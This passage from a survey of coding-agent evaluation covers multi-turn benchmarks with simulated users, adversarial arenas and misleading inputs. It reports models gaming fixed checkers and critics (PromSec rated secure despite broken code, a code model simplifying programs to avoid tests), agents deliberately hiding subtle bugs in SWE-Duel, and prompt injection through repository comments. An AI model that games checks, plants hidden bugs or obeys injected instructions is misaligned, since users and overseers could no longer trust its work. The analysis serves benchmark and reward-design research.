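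Something else about the set-up must explain the rest. When the simulator paraphrases the specification, it may lose exact details that the tests can depend on. A third of the tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, where over-strict tests were already a problem. The agents also had extra duties in the multi-turn setting, such as saving a plan and committing every revision. A useful control would keep the multi-turn set-up but have the user paste the original task description verbatim into the first message.

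Which model ranks first can depend on which model simulates the user. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Opus 4.8 when Opus 4.7 played the user, but worse when GPT-5.5 played the user. As a simulator, GPT-5.5 revealed requirements over more messages and inspected the workspace about five times as often when Opus 4.8 was the agent. The performance differences amount to only a few tasks, so they could also be due to chance.

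Simulated users can also be too cooperative. Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this inflated agents' success. A real user might lose patience, misread the code or forget a requirement, any of which could make the task harder than it was in simulation.

### Replaying real coding sessions

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, tried to make the user more realistic by starting from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They kept only the sessions in which they could restore the original code, tell what the user wanted, and check the result, which left 109 of 11,260 (about 1%). This selection favours tidy tasks with clear goals.

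The simulator gets an analysis of what the original user wanted and when they stepped in. Replaying that user's messages word for word wouldn't work, because a new agent makes different mistakes. After each of the agent's turns, the simulator either stays silent or sends a message, such as a question, a correction or a new requirement. It can leave out a request the original user had to make if the new agent has already done what was asked.

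The scoring also differs from the usual recipe. A model judge inspects the final code, runs checks and scores it against a list of goals fixed in advance. A score of at least 0.85 counts as a success. The researchers also count how often the user had to correct the agent, with a hint counting as a fifth of an explicit correction:

| Model | Success rate | Corrections per session |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
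| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Agents that succeeded more often needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92 between the two measures. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to −0.99. The pattern comes mainly from the best model and the two weakest, while the four in the middle needed almost the same number of corrections. The two measures also overlap by design, since an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct.

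Even so, the result is evidence against the strong claim that progress on benchmarks came mostly from tricks that only work on static tests. If that were true, there would be little reason to expect the leading models to need less help in conversations based on real sessions. The study has no single-turn version of the same tasks, so it can't measure how much the conversation itself lowers performance.

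The researchers tested the simulator by showing four judges pairs of conversations, one with the real user and one with the simulated user. The judges mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, which is statistically no different from guessing. Messages that look human can still leave out requirements, however. In a separate check, the simulator restated roughly 70% to 75% of what the original users had asked for, weighted by importance. The figure was similar for all seven models, so the comparison between them is probably fair.

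Scores below 100% are also hard to interpret here, because even the code from the original sessions met the success standard in only 78% of the 93 tasks where the researchers could extract it. Some goals, such as explaining a change to the user, can't appear in a code patch.

### Newer models and a less predictable user

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested close predecessors of today's leading models on 72 bug-fixing tasks. Fifty come from existing single-turn benchmarks. Each of the other 22 combines two linked bugs from a project's history, and the user normally raises the second only after the agent has fixed the first.

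The simulated user's style can change from one message to the next. It may describe a problem clearly ("Exported dates are one day early") or vaguely ("The export looks off"). It may also offer no explanation, a correct one or a wrong one, and may stick to a wrong explanation until the agent produces evidence. The researchers used 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant to estimate how often real users switch between these styles. They fixed the sequence of styles for each task in advance, so it was the same for every agent.

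After each turn, the evaluation system runs the tests, and the results influence what the user says next. The table shows the share of tasks resolved within a given number of turns for six of the 11 agents:

| Model | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 5 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
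| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 58.3% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 55.6% | 77.8% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 18.1% | 40.3% | 51.4% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 36.1% | 51.4% | 56.9% |

Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks after one turn, and GPT-6-Astra solved the most after eight. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single-turn score can't be used as a measure of interactive ability. The change in leader is weak evidence for this, because the two models' final scores differ by only four tasks, and Fable 5.1 refused some tasks, which counted as failures. Of the 55 possible pairs of agents, only five differed reliably after one turn and only five at the end.

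The researchers also report a score that rewards solving tasks in fewer turns. With a limit of five turns, an agent gets 1 point for solving a task in the first turn, 0.6 in the third and 0.2 in the fifth. This score separates 17 of the 55 pairs of agents. It is more sensitive because two agents that solve the same tasks can still differ in how many turns they take.

The rise from left to right is much too large to be chance, and every agent benefited from more turns. But the users here have unusually good information because hidden tests guide their hints, so an agent with several turns gets repeated help finding exactly what still fails. The high final scores don't mean that today's agents would fix 80% of vaguely described bugs for a user without such tests.

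Four agents also took the 50 single-bug tasks with a user who always described the problem clearly and explained its cause correctly. Speed-weighted scores were higher by 0.02 for Opus 5, 0.07 for DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash and 0.08 for GPT-6-Astra, but lower by 0.04 for Kimi-K3. Such users are rare. Only 19% of the real sessions that changed code opened with a clear problem and a correct explanation, and fewer than 1% stayed clear and correct for five turns in a row.

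UserSWE also shows how hard it is to automate this kind of test. One model judged each turn and wrote the simulated user's next message, and a second model from another company reviewed these decisions. It rewrote 41% of them, usually because the evidence didn't support the verdict or the message broke the rules for the simulated user. A benchmark that uses a single unchecked model in this role could contain many such errors.

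### Asking questions, and knowing when to stop

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) turns all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks into dialogues. The agent receives a short request based on the issue's title, and a simulated user with the full issue text answers the agent's messages. Unlike the user in Pan and colleagues' study, this one has no access to the solution. Human reviewers checked 120 dialogues and found that the simulated user stuck to the issue, pursued its goal and respected its limits in 97.5% of them.

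King and Flanigan ran each model with three scaffolds: standard OpenHands, a version that prompts the model to clear up ambiguities, and their own, which has the agent keep a list of missing details and ask about them.

| Model | Standard | Prompted to clarify | List of missing details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
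| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

With the standard scaffold, the agents rarely asked for information. Different instructions raised GPT-5-mini's score by 20 to 25 points, enough to catch up with the larger GPT-5, so much of its apparent weakness came from not asking questions rather than being unable to program. King and Flanigan found that GPT-5 did better on hard programming problems but worse on simple ones, sometimes because it asked too many questions. In one 15-minute task, it sent a long list of questions, and the user answered only two. GPT-5 didn't ask again how to handle invalid input, and guessed wrong.

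To check that the dialogue mattered, King and Flanigan made the user unavailable after the first message on a sample of 50 tasks. GPT-5-mini's score dropped from 68% to 40% and GPT-5's from 58% to 44%. The remaining scores are strikingly high given that the opening request lacked critical details. An agent can sometimes find a bug by reading the code, but many models also remember parts of SWE-bench Verified. That memory may help more on a low-information version of an old benchmark than on the original. Running the same ablation on tasks newer than the models would help separate the two explanations.

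Interaction can also make a good solution worse. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) describes a bug in the astronomy library Astropy that an agent fixed with a one-line change on its first turn. The simulated user, playing someone who makes vague requests, then asked whether the fix would work for every combination of models. The agent responded with a large rewrite that still fixed the bug but broke 10 previously passing tests. A good programmer might have tested a few combinations and left the code alone, and a better simulator, with access to the reference solution, might have accepted the first version.

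The pilot study covers only 11 tasks with one small model. Working from the original description, the agent solved three tasks and broke existing behaviour on two. With the three kinds of simulated user, it solved four, four and three tasks, and broke existing behaviour on four or five. The samples are too small to show whether conversation helps or hurts overall, but the damage to working code is worth measuring on a larger scale.

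### Does a lower interactive score mean overfitting?

A conversation is a different kind of task from a static benchmark, so a model that scores lower in conversation has not necessarily overfit to the benchmark. Its benchmark score could be accurate and still be a poor guide to how well it works with a user whose requests are vague.

To show overfitting, an evaluator would need unseen tasks as a control, as in the tests with rewritten code. SWE-INTERACT could support this comparison because it includes both DeepSWE's original tasks and older ones from SWE-bench Pro. But it has only 25 tasks from each source, so chance could easily hide a 20-point difference.

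Models may also rarely ask questions because developers trained them so heavily to finish fully specified tasks on their own. King and Flanigan's results fit this explanation, as the models could ask useful questions once the scaffold prompted them to. This side effect of training for one format would matter to users, but the skill measured by the static benchmark could still be real.

Some of the findings hold whatever caused the lower scores. Agents forget requirements that the user has clearly stated, and a poor simulator can't explain those cases. GPT-5-mini's improvement with different scaffolds is also well supported, because the tasks, tests and simulated user stayed the same. The claim that the best models lose half their ability in conversation is much less certain, because their scores fell so far even with the neutral user. Claims about which leading model is best at interaction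 are weaker still, because the differences are small and can depend on which model plays the user.

### What happens with real developers

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public projects. The most common specific purpose of a message was understanding existing code, at 18%, compared with 12% for creating new code. Benchmarks that only score patches therefore miss a large part of what people use these agents for.

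Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts, or 50% counting interruptions. Claude Code, the agent in most of the sessions, stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. About 59% of the code agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved changes.

These figures show that correction is a normal part of the work, but they don't measure failure. A user may reject code because they have changed their mind, or delete a first draft that helped them work out what they wanted. A model judge gave 87.5% of the sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. The scores exclude any sessions that developers abandoned without recording.

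The demanding developer simulated in SWE-INTERACT represents about 15% of sessions in the current version of SWE-chat. It is based on the most common persona in sessions where the agent writes practically all the code. Those sessions make up 41% of the dataset, and 37% of them have that persona. Baumann and colleagues warn that even the full dataset may not be typical, because its logs come from early adopters who chose to publish them.

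METR tested the effect of AI on real work more directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Beforehand they expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

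The trial shows that a model can do well on benchmarks without saving an expert any time, since writing prompts, waiting, and checking and correcting the code also take time. It doesn't show that the benchmark scores were inflated. The developers knew their projects unusually well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would.

METR's first results from a follow-up trial, published in February 2026, suggest a speedup instead. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The change between the two trials suggests that the models became more useful in practice while their benchmark scores were rising, but the missing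 developers and tasks make it hard to say by how much.

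## Coding against opponents and misleading input

A test suite doesn't change in response to the model's code, but in some real work another person or program is trying to make the code fail. A rival's trading program adapts to a company's own, and a contributor can hide a flaw in a change that looks harmless. Misleading text also causes problems, even when it is unintentional, such as a comment that describes an earlier version of a function.

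Researchers study two kinds of adversarial evaluation separately. In one, an opponent writes a program or task that competes with the model's. In the other, the model works alone but receives comments, explanations or requests that point towards a wrong answer.

### Fifteen rounds of CodeClash

In CodeClash, models write programs that play games against each other. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 meets o3 at BattleSnake, in which programs steer snakes around a grid and try to outlive each other. Each round has four steps:

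1. Both models edit their programs. Each has a short description of the game and a folder with the rules and some sample players. It can take up to 30 turns, and decides for itself whether to read the rules, write tests or start coding.
2. The two programs play. The one with the higher score wins the round, and an invalid program loses.
3. The system copies the results and the game logs into both folders.
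4. The models start editing again. They remember nothing from the previous round except what they wrote in the folder. They can't see the opponent's program, so they have to work out from the logs why they won or lost.

Each tournament has 15 rounds, and the model that wins more rounds wins the tournament. Yang and colleagues ran ten tournaments for every pair of eight models in each of six games, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds.

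They turned the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning a tournament is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance. The table shows the overall ratings and those for three of the games. In Core War, small programs try to crash each other in a shared memory, and in Halite they compete for resources.

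| Model | Overall | Core War | Halite | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1408 | 1248 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1522 | 1599 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1576 | 1277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1111 | 1233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 926 | 1185 | 1429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 1186 | 978 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1004 | 1170 | 824 | 886 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 952 | 929 | 784 | 945 |

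The overall ranking hides large differences between games. By these ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would beat GPT-5 in 93% of Core War tournaments and lose to it in 88% of poker tournaments. GPT-5 mini comes second in poker and last in Core War. Each single-game rating is based on 70 tournaments, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

CodeClash also separates models that score about the same on a static benchmark. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved almost the same share of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks, but GPT-5's overall CodeClash rating implies that it would win 69% of tournaments against Claude Sonnet 4. Finding a winning strategy is a different task from fixing a described bug, and GPT-5's advantage also depends on the six games the researchers chose.

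### Learning from defeat

Yang and colleagues conclude that models are bad at changing their approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but less than a third of those that followed a loss. For o3, the win rate was 65% overall and 26% after a loss.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent or playing a game it plays badly. Suppose a model wins 95% of rounds in two-thirds of its match-ups and 23% in the other third, or 71% overall. Most of its losses come from the hard match-ups, so its chance of winning the round after a loss is only about 31%, even if it plays as well as before. A fairer test would compare each result with the model's usual win rate against the same opponent in the same game.

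The researchers also observed more directly how models reacted to the logs. Even the best models invented reasons for a defeat or changed their programs without checking whether the change helped. Over the rounds, the models' folders also became messier and filled with redundant code.

In a typical round, o3 changed 51 lines, while the Claude Sonnet models and Qwen3-Coder changed more than 400. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between such habits and winning. Only the result of a game counts, so untidy code hurts a model only if it causes a mistake within 15 rounds. It would do more harm to a company that has to maintain its code for years, as METR's maintainers showed when they rejected many patches that had passed the tests.

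Human programmers still outperform these models, all of which date from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against a program written by a human expert. Yang and colleagues also arranged human-written programs into two ladders, one with 58 programs for the game RobotRumble and one with 264 for Core War. A model plays seven rounds against each program and moves up to the next if it wins most of them, including the last. No model finished either ladder in five runs.

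It's harder to say how far short the models fell. The researchers report GPT-5 mini's results as the best, at rank 57 of 58 in RobotRumble and 260 of 264 in Core War. If the ranks count upwards from the weakest program, GPT-5 mini nearly reached the top, which fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that a substantial gap remains. Most runs ended because the model lost the final round rather than the majority of rounds, so the final-round rule may also have stopped some models that were otherwise good enough.

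### Seeing the rival's code

Yang and colleagues gave three models playing Core War a copy of their opponent's code from the previous round, to see whether this would help them adapt. Reading the code clearly didn't guarantee an advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened the copy in 99% of rounds, and its win rate fell by 1.8 points. GPT-5 opened it in only 13%, yet its win rate rose by 7.8 points to 74.6%. These changes may be partly chance, since each pair played ten tournaments.

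*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies this kind of learning. Agents first write a program from a description and a minimal example. After each round, every agent receives the logs, the leaderboard and all its rivals' programs, then revises its own program. Four of the six tasks are games: chess, bridge, poker and Gomoku (five in a row). In the other two, agents have no opponent and try to make code run faster.

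Fu and colleagues measure starting point and improvement separately. In the games, the starting score is the average win rate of an agent's first program against the other first programs. To measure improvement, they play each version of a program against all the versions that any agent wrote in any round, and fit a straight line to the average win rates. If an agent's four versions score 40%, 46%, 50% and 56%, the slope is 5.2 points per round.

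They find that agents that start well don't reliably improve quickly. Some agents started badly but overtook rivals that had been well ahead. Agents also had trouble learning from their own logs and from their rivals' code at the same time.

Fu and colleagues interpret improvement as a separate ability that single-attempt benchmarks miss. They may be right, but improvement and single-attempt scores would partly diverge even without a separate ability. An agent whose first program is strong has less room to improve. One whose first program crashes by bad luck gets a low starting score and a steep slope. Copying the leader's program would also produce a steep slope. Copying might be sensible in ordinary development, but it would be little evidence of whether the agent could have found the improvement itself.

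### Hiding a bug and finding it

In Minn, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Duel*, agents compete by writing tasks for each other. The author of a task adds a feature to a real project and hides a bug in it, and the reviewer tries to deliver a correct version. The author prepares the task in three sessions, each of which starts without memory of the others:

1. It writes a feature, a description and tests. The new tests and the project's existing tests must pass.
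2. It adds a subtle bug and a hidden test. The hidden test must pass on the original feature and fail on the faulty one, while all the visible tests still pass.
3. It receives only what the reviewer will see, and has to find and fix its own bug. If it can't, the system discards the task, since the bug may be impossible to find.

One author added a function called get_or_create to SQLAlchemy, a Python database library. The function looks up a stored value and creates one if none exists. The faulty version treats a stored value of None as missing and creates a replacement. The reviewer isn't told about the bug and sees what looks like an ordinary contribution.

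The reviewer can edit the code or leave it alone. Its score is

reviewer's point = E × F × B,

where E, F and B are 1 if the existing tests, the feature tests and the hidden bug test pass, and 0 otherwise. Deleting the feature would remove the bug but fail the feature tests. If the reviewer doesn't get the point, the author does.

A match covers 15 projects, and the two agents take both roles on each, for 30 turns in all. If an author fails five times to produce a valid task for a project, the reviewer gets the point automatically. The final ranking uses only who won each match. Eleven combinations of model and scaffold played 50 matches, and the table shows eight of them:

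| Rank | Agent | Valid tasks written (of 15) | Turns won as author | Bugs fixed as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 13 | 11.3% | 98.3% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.8, mini-swe-agent | 15 | 27.3% | 85.7% |
| 3 | GPT-5.5, mini-swe-agent | 13 | 10.4% | 96.4% |
| 4 | Kimi K2.7 Code, mini-swe-agent | 13 | 15.6% | 88.3% |
| 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, mini-swe-agent | 15 | 18.5% | 89.9% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 15 | 7.3% | 83.9% |
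| 10 | MiniMax M3, mini-swe-agent | 5 | 2.0% | 70.5% |
| 11 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, mini-swe-agent | 10 | 2.7% | 61.8% |

*The last column leaves out automatic points.*

GPT-5.5 was the best at finding bugs, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the best at hiding them, but only with one of its two scaffolds. The overall ranking is much less certain. Agents in adjacent places do not differ reliably, and the 95% interval for the top agent's rank runs from first to fifth. Removing the automatic points also changes the order, moving Nemotron 3 Ultra from ninth place to third. Nine of Nemotron's ten wins as an author came from a single task.

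The hidden tests seem mostly fair. Minn and colleagues checked 50 of the 158 turns that reviewers had lost only on the hidden test. In 45 the bug was still there, in three the test had rejected a valid fix, and two were unclear.

An arena like this could stay difficult as models improve, because stronger models may write harder tasks. Minn and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek V4 Pro review tasks written by three versions of GLM. DeepSeek failed on one of 12 tasks by GLM-5.1, none of 13 by GLM-5.2 and six of 14 by GLM-5.3. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and comes from one family of models. The difficulty of the tasks is also limited, because models can only use bugs that they can find themselves.

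Minn and colleagues don't compare their ranking with static benchmarks, but two of the models can be roughly compared. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 in Cursor's closed version of SWE-bench Multilingual. With mini-swe-agent, it also ranks just above GPT-5.5 in SWE-Duel, but because of the bugs it hid. Its fix rate as a reviewer was 10.7 points lower than GPT-5.5's, even though GPT-5.5 also had to review Opus 4.8's tasks, which were the hardest in the tournament.

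A model working on SWE-bench knows from the issue that something is wrong and usually has a description of the problem, whereas a SWE-Duel reviewer has to suspect code that passes every test it can see. A model can be good at fixing problems it has been given and still be careless when reviewing code that appears to work, so the reversal isn't a sign that Opus 4.8's static score is inflated.

Nemotron won nine of its ten turns with a task that shows how hard this is when the visible evidence is misleading. The new feature exempts certain web addresses from a security check. A comment in the code implies that a listed address is itself exempt, but the program exempts only the addresses below it, and the visible tests match the program's behavior. Nine of ten reviewers left the bug in. Eight of the nine had looked at the faulty condition, and five reported the mismatch but treated it as a documentation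 error.

### Misleading comments and hints

Those reviewers had to decide whether to believe the comment or the code. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem on a larger scale by asking models what short Python programs would output. It used 800 programs from CRUXEval, a set of small machine-written functions, and 479 questions from LiveCodeBench based on human solutions to LeetCode problems.

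The researchers then added false text that didn't change the result. For incr_list, they might add a comment or print statement saying that the loop leaves the list unchanged. A false hint suggests a specific wrong answer, for example that [1, 2, 3] stays [1, 2, 3].

When 17 models had to answer immediately, misleading comments lowered their scores by an average of 12 points on CRUXEval and 16 on LiveCodeBench. Print statements had a similar effect. False hints lowered scores by 7 points on CRUXEval and 18 on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because models rely more on hints when the program is hard to follow. Telling the models to ignore the comments made almost no difference.

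Working through the program step by step reduced the average loss caused by false hints from 20% of the original score to 6%, and the loss caused by misleading comments from 24% to 15%. So part of the problem is that a model that can't trace the program step by step has to rely on whatever clues are available.

Models trained to reason at length before answering were almost perfect on the original LiveCodeBench questions. False hints affected them very differently:

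| Model | Original score | With false hints | Average reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 79.3% | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | 71.6% | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 1,518 → 3,713 |

The original scores were nearly the same, so nobody could have predicted these differences from them. o3-mini lost more points at high reasoning effort than at low effort, though some of its longest answers may have reached the 20,000-token limit. DeepSeek-R1 nearly tripled the length of its reasoning and almost always rejected the hint. QwQ-32B usually rejected it too, but on four questions it had the right answer, kept doubting it because of the hint, and eventually wrote "Hmm" thousands of times.

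Among the 17 other models, those with higher original scores tended to be somewhat more resistant. Each model's average relative loss from comments, print statements and hints has a correlation of about −0.5 with its original score. But this depends heavily on one weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, which lost about 41% of its score. Without it, the correlation is about −0.3, which could easily be chance with so few models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest original score of the 17 and resisted misleading comments well, but false hints lowered its LiveCodeBench score by 32 points, more than any other model's.

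These drops don't measure overfitting, because the original questions contained no comments. Lam and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on predicting what code does, not on writing it. Today's agents can usually run a program to see its output, which would expose most of these false hints.

### False explanations in issue reports

People who report a bug often include a theory about its cause, and the theory can be wrong. In one SWE-bench issue, a scikit-learn function that should have calculated an average score for the labels a user chose ignored that choice and averaged over all labels. The user thought the function went wrong whenever label 0 was in the chosen set. An agent believed the user and added a special case for label 0, which left the bug in place.

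*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models accept a false explanation of a bug. The researchers chose SWE-bench Verified issues that at least three of five models had solved in their original form. A language model read each gold patch and wrote a plausible but wrong explanation of the bug, which the researchers added to the issue. An agent worked on the altered issue until it had gathered enough information to act. Each model under test then took over and chose the next step. A judge model decided whether the tested model had accepted the false explanation, questioned it, or done something in between.

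Faulty instructions misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 20% of cases, GPT-4o in 35% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 49%. These rates cover all the benchmark's tasks with faulty instructions, which may include web tasks as well as code. DeepSeek's reasoning model was misled in only 5%, but some cases were too long for it to complete.

The rates don't show how many bugs would have remained unfixed, because the experiment ends before an agent that makes the wrong edit could see a test fail and correct it. The judge's scores also matched human ratings on only 76% of a sample from the whole benchmark.

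Because the test uses SWE-bench Verified, a model that remembers the gold patch can reject a false explanation without investigating. Contamination could therefore make it look more careful than it is. Repeating the test on issues newer than the models would show whether they are still sceptical when they can't remember the fix.

A hostile instruction is more dangerous than a wrong theory. In one form of prompt injection, someone puts instructions in a repository, for instance in a comment or documentation file, for the agent to do something its user never requested. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which hidden instructions led web agents to take harmful actions.

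Resisting hostile instructions takes a different skill from catching mistakes in a bug report. A mistaken bug report is written in good faith, so the agent only has to check its explanation against the code. Checking facts isn't enough against a hostile instruction, because every statement in it may be true. The agent has to recognise that the text has no authority over it. A high score on SWE-bench is therefore no evidence that an agent is safe to use on a repository that strangers can edit, and how rarely false explanations mislead it is only weak evidence.

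### Security methods tested with different prompts

Most of the failures described so far involve skills that ordinary coding benchmarks don't test, so they provide little evidence about overfitting. Methods for making models write secure code offer a better test, because their developers tuned them to do well on a particular measure, usually the share of programs in which an automatic checker finds no security weakness. If a model has learned to write secure code through one of these methods, rewording the request should make little difference to the security of its code.

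Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, examined three such methods:

- SVEN adds a learned sequence of numbers, called a prefix, to the model's input to steer it towards secure code.
- SafeCoder trains the model further on examples of secure programming.
- PromSec has a model write a program, checks it for weaknesses, and uses a repaired version to improve the prompt. It repeats this until the checker finds nothing or a limit is reached.

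The researchers changed the comments in the prompts and first scored the results by each method's own measure. When they reworded instructions as a beginner's informal questions, SVEN's share of programs rated secure fell by 9 points from 93.7%, and SafeCoder's fell by 2.7 points from 89.0%. When they reversed the security advice, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation", SVEN's share fell by 13 points and SafeCoder's by 8.

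The informal questions are a clearer test of overfitting than the reversed advice because the requested program stays the same. Reversed advice is a request for less secure code, so a model that complies may just be following instructions.

However, one result suggests that the model is doing more than following the advice in the prompt. SVEN has a second prefix that steers the model towards insecure code. With this prefix, reversing the security advice raised the share of secure programs from 35.2% to 46.3%, whereas a model that simply followed the advice should have produced fewer secure programs. Both changes make sense if each prefix works best on prompts like those in its training and less well on unfamiliar ones, which would be overfitting to the wording of the prompts. Researchers could test this by giving the same changed prompts to the model without any prefix and measuring how much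 its results change.

PromSec's score rose with every change, from 88% to as much as 98%. Tessa and colleagues suspected that the checker was partly responsible. These checkers scan code for known patterns of weakness without running it, so a program that doesn't work can get a clean report. The researchers therefore ran all three methods on CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks whose tests check both that a program works and that it is secure:

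| Method | No weakness found by the checker CodeQL | Passes the tests | Passes with informal questions | Passes with reversed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

*The first two columns of figures are for the original prompts.*

Tessa and colleagues emphasise a different figure, the share of programs that pass both the tests and every checker. They often report that this share is higher than the share that pass the tests, whether or not they pass the checkers. This is impossible, so the test results are the safer guide.

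The low pass rates on the original prompts mainly reflect weak underlying models rather than fragility. The models behind SVEN are small and old, and even without the prefix they solve only 7% to 19% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt. Adding the prefix lowers that rate by about one or two points. The models would probably have failed most of these tasks with any security method.

The further drops after the prompts changed are also less certain than they appear. SafeCoder's 3.0% is about 20 programs out of 670, and because the model made ten attempts at each of 67 tasks, all 20 could come from two tasks. With informal questions, SafeCoder also produced no code in more than half of its attempts, compared with about a quarter before. Failing to produce code is a serious fault in a product, but it doesn't mean the programs SafeCoder did write were less secure.

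PromSec is the clearest case of a method tuned to its own test. Its repair process stops when the checker reports no more problems, which can happen because the repair broke the program. One task called for code that reads a record from a web request. PromSec wrote a function that treats the request as the wrong type of object and crashes immediately, yet CodeQL, a second checker and GPT-4o all rated the program secure. On the original prompts, 60% of PromSec's programs didn't work. With informal questions, that share rose to 76%, while the share that passed CodeQL rose to 99.6%.

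## Making evaluations and training rewards harder to overfit

PromSec could satisfy its checker with broken programs because the checker never changed. Fixed benchmarks become less useful in a similar way, as developers and models gradually adapt to what the tests miss. Researchers have responded with tests that change during training, private or specially written tasks, and proposals to publish more of the evidence behind each score.

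### Test writers that keep learning

When fixed rules determine the tests, a program that always answers "yes" can keep being rewarded by luck. A tester that learns from past programs could start choosing inputs whose answer is "no", and the program would stop getting those rewards.

*RLAC* (2025) describes a way to do this with a second model, called a critic:

1. The code model writes several programs for a problem.
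2. The critic reads each program and proposes a test that the program is likely to fail.
3. A validator, a separate tool that takes no part in the training, checks the proposed test and the program's result.
4. Training rewards the critic for valid tests that expose an error, and the code model for programs that survive.

One test can be enough because a correct program has to pass all of them. If R(t) is 1 when the program passes test t and 0 when it fails, then

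correct = the minimum of R(t) over all possible tests t.

A perfect critic would find a failing test whenever one existed, but a real critic misses some errors, so the reward is still a proxy for correctness. However, the code model can't rely for long on the critic missing the same errors.

The researchers used the critic to train two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 2,000 problems, running 192,000 tests. A rival method used fixed tests on about 22,000 problems and ran 7.86 million tests. The stronger version's average score across five coding benchmarks rose from 55.1% to 56.6% with the critic and to 55.9% with the fixed tests.

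Another run used a frozen critic. Over three rounds, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the adapting critic's share stayed above 39%. The code model also improved less with the frozen critic, by 0.6 points compared with 1.8, so the drop probably doesn't mean that the model was making fewer errors. The frozen critic's tests had become minor variations of earlier ones, and the code model avoided them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs.

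The gains are very small. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the reported gains of 0.6 and 1.8 points amount to one and three extra problems solved. On LiveCodeBench, the full method raised one model's score by one point and left the other's unchanged. The change in the detection rate is better evidence than the final scores that the critic needs to adapt.

An experiment with short biographies shows more clearly how a model can exploit a fixed critic. Before training, the model's biographies averaged 19.6 correct facts and 12.1 wrong ones. Training with the adapting critic changed this to 21.6 correct and 4.8 wrong. With the fixed critic, the model averaged only 17.8 correct and 3.8 wrong. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 82.5% compared with 81.7%, but it achieved this by writing less.

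### When the tests are wrong

A critic is useful only if its tests are right. When *RLAC* replaced the validator's verdicts on biographies with random ones, the model became slightly less accurate than it was before training. Small, consistent errors may be more harmful in code, because a critic can learn to look for them. If the validator's reference solution mishandles empty lists, the critic earns a reward each time it tests a correct program on an empty list, and the code model learns to copy the mistake.

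*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) focuses on training a model to write tests. The model receives a problem and a faulty program, and writes one input and the output a correct program should give. It earns one reward if that output matches a reference solution's, and another if the faulty program then fails the test.

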